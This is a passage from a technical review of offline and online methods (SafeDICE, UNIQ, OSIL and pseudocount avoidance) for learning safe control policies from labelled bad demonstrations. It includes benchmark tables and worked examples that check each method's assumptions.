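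To estimate the two occupancies, the researchers either averaged state visits over sampled trajectories or trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data like its training examples. The printed pseudocode then adds the divergence to each action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. The divergence is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels out of the average policy update and would hardly affect what the policy learns (derived here). Including each state's share of the divergence in the reward would work, and the researchers' code may do that.

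The first tests used small grid worlds where stepping on lava ends the episode with no reward. The bad demonstrators were agents trained to walk into the lava. The table shows how many frames of practice (in thousands) the learner needed to reach 85% success, averaged over 20 random initialisations. PPO is the same reinforcement-learning algorithm without the avoidance term.

| Grid | PPO | With avoidance, averaged visits | With avoidance, autoencoder |
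|---|---|---|---|
| ThinHallways | 27 | 37 | 26 |
| SuperFlower | 972 | 304 | 640 |
| SuperGrid | 178 | 106 | 162 |
| LavaCrossing 1 | 891 | 855 | 842 |
| LavaCrossing 2 | 436 | 423 | 418 |
| LavaAvoidance | 70 | 48 | 68 |

Simple averaging reduced the practice needed by 31% to 69% on three grids, made almost no difference on two and slowed learning on one. The autoencoder was more consistent, but it saved less than 10% on every grid except SuperFlower. These figures use the best avoidance weight for each grid and have no standard deviations, so the small differences may be noise. The method worked best where the lava was in a separate area, such as a room with one entrance. In one grid, the final policy also stayed one cell further from the lava than PPO's did.

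Three-dimensional worlds, where the learner sees only camera images, have too many possible observations for this approach. Venuto and colleagues instead trained an image model on what the demonstrator saw. They used the model to compute a pseudocount $N(x)$, an estimate of how often the demonstrator had seen something like image $x$, and added a bonus of $\alpha/\sqrt{N(x)}$ to the reward. An image with a pseudocount of 100 earns a tenth of the bonus that an image with a pseudocount of 1 earns.

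Success rates rose considerably in these worlds, and some runs that had failed without the bonus succeeded with it. The researchers advise caution, partly because results depend on the random seeds. In the pavement task, the road takes up the whole left side of the world and entering it ends the episode, so a learner that avoids the road has little left to search. In another task, the demonstrator walks to the arm of a T-shaped maze that doesn't contain the goal, so a learner that avoids him has only the correct arm left to try.

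The bonus is never negative, so it has the same survival bias as GAIL's reward. At the best reported weight, $\alpha=0.1$, a pseudocount of 1 would give a bonus of 0.1 per step, so eleven such steps would give more reward than reaching the goal, which gives at most 1 (calculated here). The weight has to be low enough that wandering through unfamiliar places doesn't give more reward than reaching the goal. Unlike the offline methods below, this one requires the learner to practise in the environment, where it may run into the danger before learning to avoid it.

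### Subtracting the bad share

SafeDICE works entirely from recordings and has no reward. It assumes that the unlabelled set is a mixture of two kinds of behaviour, preferred and non-preferred, with a bad share $b$ (written $\alpha$ in the paper):

$$\rho_U=(1-b)\,\rho_G+b\,\rho_B,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho_G=\frac{\rho_U-b\,\rho_B}{1-b}.$$

Here $\rho_G$ is the occupancy measure of the good behaviour in the mixture, none of which is labelled. The learner then minimises its KL divergence from this estimate, as in ordinary imitation.

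The mixture in the ContraDICE example is 80% reckless driving and has the distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Subtracting 0.8 times the reckless driver's distribution, (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), leaves (0.12, 0.06, 0.02). Dividing by 0.2 gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is exactly the careful driver's distribution. The next table, calculated for this report, shows the results when the assumed share is wrong.

| Assumed bad share | Brake early | Change lanes | Close up |
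|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 (true) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.30 | −0.40 |

Even an assumed share of 0.7 leaves the car closing up more than a quarter of the time. At 0.9 the subtraction produces a negative probability, and the reward that SafeDICE computes from it would need the logarithm of a negative number. To avoid trial runs, Jang and colleagues estimate the share from the data:

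$$\hat b=\min_{s,a}\frac{\rho_U(s,a)}{\rho_B(s,a)}.$$

This is the largest share that can be subtracted without making any pair negative. In the example the ratios are 2, 1 and 0.83, so $\hat b$ is 0.83 and the car never closes up. With exact ratios, the estimate is never below the true share, and it equals the true share if the reckless driver has at least one habit that the careful driver never shows. Otherwise the learner overshoots the careful driver, moving away from the bad data along the same line as PN-GAIL. Jang and colleagues prove that this error is small when the careful driver almost never does something that the reckless driver does often. Their proof has a sign error that doesn't affect this conclusion. If $\epsilon$ is the smallest value of $\rho_G/\rho_B$, the corrected bound on the total variation distance is $\epsilon$, not $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ (derived here).

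The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to separate the labelled bad set from the unlabelled set, and convert its outputs into the ratios $\rho_U/\rho_B$.
2. Set $\hat b$ to the smallest of these ratios over the unlabelled data.
3. Solve a convex minimisation that turns the subtraction into a weight for each unlabelled pair while respecting the Bellman flow equations.
4. Clone the unlabelled data with those weights.

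The second step is fragile because it depends on the most extreme of many noisy estimates. If the classifier assigns a single unlabelled pair a 99% probability of being bad, the ratio for that pair is about 0.01. The algorithm then subtracts almost nothing, and the learner clones the whole mixture (derived here).

### How well the subtraction works

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on three simulated control tasks with safety constraints. Both the preferred and the non-preferred policy were good at the task, but the non-preferred one broke the constraint. The labelled sets had 10 to 80 non-preferred trajectories, and the unlabelled sets had 2,000 to 5,000 trajectories. The table gives average costs, which measure how much a policy breaks the constraint. DWBC, the weighted-cloning method, used the best of eight settings.

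| Task | Preferred demonstrations | Cloning | DWBC | SafeDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 72 | 184 | 190 | 155 |
| Walker | 56 | 152 | 106 | 69 |
| Quadruped | 97 | 178 | 167 | 148 |

All three learners' returns were between 98% and 101% of the reference, so SafeDICE lowered the cost without making the robots worse at the task. But it came close to the preferred demonstrations only on Walker. COptiDICE, an offline method that used the true rewards and costs, had lower costs on the other two tasks.

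On Walker, the estimated share also outperformed each fixed value the researchers tried between 0 and 0.8. Removing the labelled bad data made the results worse.

The subtraction can only remove habits that the labelled set contains. Suppose 2% of the unlabelled driving consists of running red lights, but none of the labelled bad drives includes it. The formula attributes all of it to the careful driver, so with $b=0.8$ it makes up 10% of the behaviour to copy, five times its share of the unlabelled data (calculated here). Seo and colleagues found that SafeDICE broke the cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks, which they attribute to gaps in its set of bad demonstrations.

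### Avoidance as cooperation

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2025), in *No Experts, No Problem*, return to maximising distance from the bad demonstrator. Their approach combines a maximum-entropy objective, inverse Q-learning and unlabelled data, three elements that Hoang, Mai and Varakantham had set out in *UNIQ* (2024), a preprint on the same problem. UNIQ's objective is

$$\min_\pi\ \min_r\ \mathbb{E}_B[r]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-H(\pi)+\psi(r),$$

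where $\psi$ is a convex penalty on the reward, as in the derivation of GAIL. The best reward is low for the bad demonstrator and high for the learner. Unlike in GAIL, the reward and the policy both minimise the same quantity, so training is cooperative. Solving for the reward turns the problem into

$$\max_\pi\ \psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_B)+H(\pi).$$

(The printed version has a minus sign before the entropy, but the objective implies a plus.) UNIQ thus maximises the kind of distance that GAIL minimises.

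Cooperative training stops the policy and discriminator from working against each other, but the learner still tends to overshoot. For example, if $\psi$ is half the squared reward, averaged over the unlabelled data, the learner in the three-pair example brakes early more than 99% of the time and almost stops changing lanes (calculated here).

Inverse Q-learning avoids training the reward and the policy separately. It learns only the values $Q(s,a)$, which imply both of the others:

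$$\pi(a|s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

The problem becomes a single minimisation over $Q$. This minimisation has one optimum when the same technique imitates an expert, but Hoang and colleagues note that the avoidance version is neither convex nor concave. Training may therefore stop at a suboptimal solution.

The labelled bad set is too small to estimate $\mathbb{E}_B[r]$ well, so UNIQ computes it from the unlabelled data, weighting each state-action pair by $\rho_B/\rho_U$. Two classifiers estimate this ratio beforehand. In the driving example, the weights are 0.5 for braking early, 1 for changing lanes and 1.2 for closing up.

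The last step trains the policy by cloning the unlabelled data with a weight of $e^{Q-V}$ on each pair. Hoang and colleagues argue that the reweighting makes the outcome independent of the quality of the unlabelled data. This holds for $\mathbb{E}_B[r]$ when the ratios are exact, but not for the cloning step, which gives no weight to actions that are absent from the recordings (derived here). The learner therefore won't stop the car in the fast lane if no recorded driver did so, but it also can't do better than the best behaviour in the recordings.

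### Results on safety benchmarks

The main tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to goals or presses buttons while avoiding hazards. The unlabelled data mixed 1,600 trajectories from an unconstrained policy with 1,600, 400 or 100 from a safe one. The table shows return and then cost for the mixtures with 1,600 and 100 safe trajectories. The cost limit is 25 on the first three tasks and 50 on Car-Button.

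| Task, good : bad | Cloning | SafeDICE | UNIQ | Safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal, 1 : 1 | 26.8, 43 | 26.6, 36 | 20.7, 24 | 25.3, 22 |
| Point-Goal, 1 : 16 | 27.1, 51 | 27.1, 51 | 26.4, 41 | 25.3, 22 |
| Car-Goal, 1 : 1 | 32.0, 43 | 29.8, 36 | 21.0, 15 | 25.7, 21 |
| Car-Goal, 1 : 16 | 35.2, 56 | 35.1, 56 | 34.3, 53 | 25.7, 21 |
| Point-Button, 1 : 1 | 25.9, 93 | 23.0, 67 | 8.8, 12 | 15.6, 24 |
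| Point-Button, 1 : 16 | 30.6, 131 | 30.3, 129 | 14.9, 56 | 15.6, 24 |
| Car-Button, 1 : 1 | 14.1, 132 | 11.8, 116 | 2.3, 36 | 4.1, 52 |
| Car-Button, 1 : 16 | 24.8, 224 | 24.7, 233 | 14.0, 144 | 4.1, 52 |

UNIQ had the lowest cost on every task and mixture. With equal amounts of good and bad data, it was the only method to meet the cost limit, and it did so on all four tasks. But its returns on those tasks were 18% to 44% below the safe policy's, and on three of them it was more cautious than the policy it should ideally have recovered. Hoang and colleagues say returns were low on the button tasks because avoiding the undesired actions left no high-return options. The overshoot in the driving example suggests that the objective is also partly responsible.

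A method with a low average cost can still have a few runs with very high costs. On Point-Goal with equal data, the worst tenth of UNIQ's runs had an average cost of 101, compared with 90 for DWBC and 106 for plain cloning.

On two running tasks with a speed limit, UNIQ also broke the limit much less than DWBC and SafeDICE did, with only five labelled bad trajectories. The safe and unsafe policies get nearly the same return on these tasks.

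### Inferring a cost

OSIL, the third offline method, assumes that nearly all the unlabelled trajectories show the task done well, although some are unsafe, so it clones them to learn the task. It then learns a safety cost from the bad set and adjusts the cloned policy to lower that cost. Unlike SafeDICE, it doesn't require every unlabelled trajectory to be either fully safe or fully unsafe.

The cost model gives each state-action pair a value between 0 and 1. It learns from pairs of five-step segments, one from the bad set and one from the unlabelled set. If $C$ is a segment's total discounted cost, training raises

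$$\frac{e^{C_{\text{bad}}}}{e^{C_{\text{bad}}}+e^{C_{\text{unlabelled}}}}.$$

Ignoring the discount, a bad segment at 0.8 per step totals 4.0 and an unlabelled one at 0.3 totals 1.5, so this fraction is 0.92. Some comparisons are wrong because the unlabelled set also contains unsafe segments, but the bad set is worse on average. A second training term gives neighbouring steps of a trajectory similar internal representations. Removing it raised the cost on every task except Swimmer.

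From the cost model, OSIL estimates the long-run cost $Q_c(s,a)$ of each action. The policy then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_U[\log\pi(a|s)]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big],$$

where $s_0$ is a starting state. The weight $\kappa$ (written $\alpha$ in the paper) rises when the policy's actions cost more than the recorded ones. The theory behind OSIL includes a limit on cost, but this practical version has only a penalty, so a designer sets how strongly to avoid danger and not how much danger to allow.

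Burnwal and colleagues justify the cloning term with a bound on how far the learner's return can fall below that of the recorded behaviour. The bound is loose, since with $\gamma=0.99$ and a KL divergence of at most 0.01 in every state, it allows a loss of 20 times the largest advantage of any action (calculated here).

### Returns, costs and wrong labels

Burnwal and colleagues used recorded data from six simulated tasks. The unlabelled set contained every trajectory with more than half of the total reward, and the bad set contained 50 trajectories that also had a cost in the top 30%.

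| Task | Bad set: return, cost | Unlabelled set: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4,007, 616 | 2,810, 125 |
| Swimmer | 202, 155 | 158, 110 |
| Ant | 2,927, 460 | 2,615, 122 |
| Circle | 47.9, 248 | 43.8, 130 |
| Goal | 23.3, 84 | 20.5, 39 |
| Button | 30.7, 169 | 27.2, 85 |

OSIL's costs were comparable to those of a constrained reinforcement-learning method that had the true rewards and costs. SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning on most tasks. Burnwal and colleagues attribute this to SafeDICE's assumption that there are only two kinds of behaviour, though a poor estimate of the share of bad behaviour would have the same effect. They report an average advantage of nearly 2.8 times for OSIL over the best alternative. That ratio is hard to interpret if it comes from their normalised cost, where zero means the same cost as the constrained method rather than no danger.

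In all six tasks, the bad set has a higher return than the unlabelled set. A cost model could therefore learn to penalise whatever leads to a high return, such as speed, and still rank most segments correctly. This may partly explain why OSIL got a lower return on Goal and Button with its learned cost than with the true one. On the three speed-limited tasks (Walker, Swimmer and Ant), the learned and true costs gave almost identical results.

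To test the effect of label noise, the researchers replaced 20% of the bad set on the Circle task with trajectories from the unlabelled set. OSIL still did better than all the alternatives. In a second test with 0%, 10%, 20% and 50% wrong labels, its performance fell as the noise increased.

This noise is mild, as the driving example shows. Replacing a fifth of the reckless driver's recordings with unlabelled ones changes the labelled set from (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) to (0.12, 0.30, 0.58). The difference between the labelled and unlabelled sets shrinks by 20% but keeps its direction. With exact ratios, SafeDICE would still return the policy (0.7, 0.3, 0), because it would subtract a larger share (derived here). A labeller who consistently marks one safe style of driving as bad would also change the direction, but the experiment didn't test that.

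None of the algorithms learned a safe policy when the bad set on Circle and Goal also included trajectories with low reward. Burnwal and colleagues point out that an agent can earn little reward in many ways, such as standing still, circling or heading in any wrong direction. Fifty trajectories can't cover all of these, and including low-reward examples leaves less room for unsafe ones.

### When the unlabelled data contain little good behaviour

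The offline methods have different requirements for the unlabelled data. SafeDICE needs a mixture of two kinds of behaviour, and its labelled set must include every type of bad behaviour. UNIQ needs recordings of good actions to clone. OSIL needs most trajectories to perform the task well, whether or not they are safe, and Burnwal and colleagues name this as its main limitation.

SafeDICE becomes more sensitive to errors as the share of good trajectories falls, because its formula divides by that share, $1-b$. With four bad trajectories for each good one, an error of 0.01 in an estimated occupancy grows to 0.05. At sixteen to one, it grows to 0.17 (calculated here). In Jang and colleagues' own tests on Walker, SafeDICE still outperformed the alternatives at four to one. In the UNIQ experiments at sixteen to one, its costs were within 4% of plain cloning's.

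UNIQ's costs also rose as the share of good data fell. It met the cost limit on all four Safety Gym tasks when half the unlabelled data was good, on one when a fifth was good, and on none when 6% was good. On Car-Goal with 6% good data, its cost was 53, only slightly below cloning's 56.

When Burnwal and colleagues reduced OSIL's unlabelled set on Circle from 673 trajectories to 100, performance declined gradually. They didn't vary the share of safe trajectories separately. The cost model should get less information as that share falls, because more of its comparisons are between two unsafe segments.

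If the unlabelled set comes entirely from the bad demonstrator, the three offline methods have no good behaviour to recover. SafeDICE's estimate of the bad demonstrator's share is 1, so its subtraction formula becomes zero divided by zero. UNIQ can only choose among the bad demonstrator's own actions. OSIL can't distinguish the unlabelled set from the labelled bad one, so it clones the bad demonstrator. The method of Venuto and colleagues could still learn the task, because its reward doesn't come from recordings.
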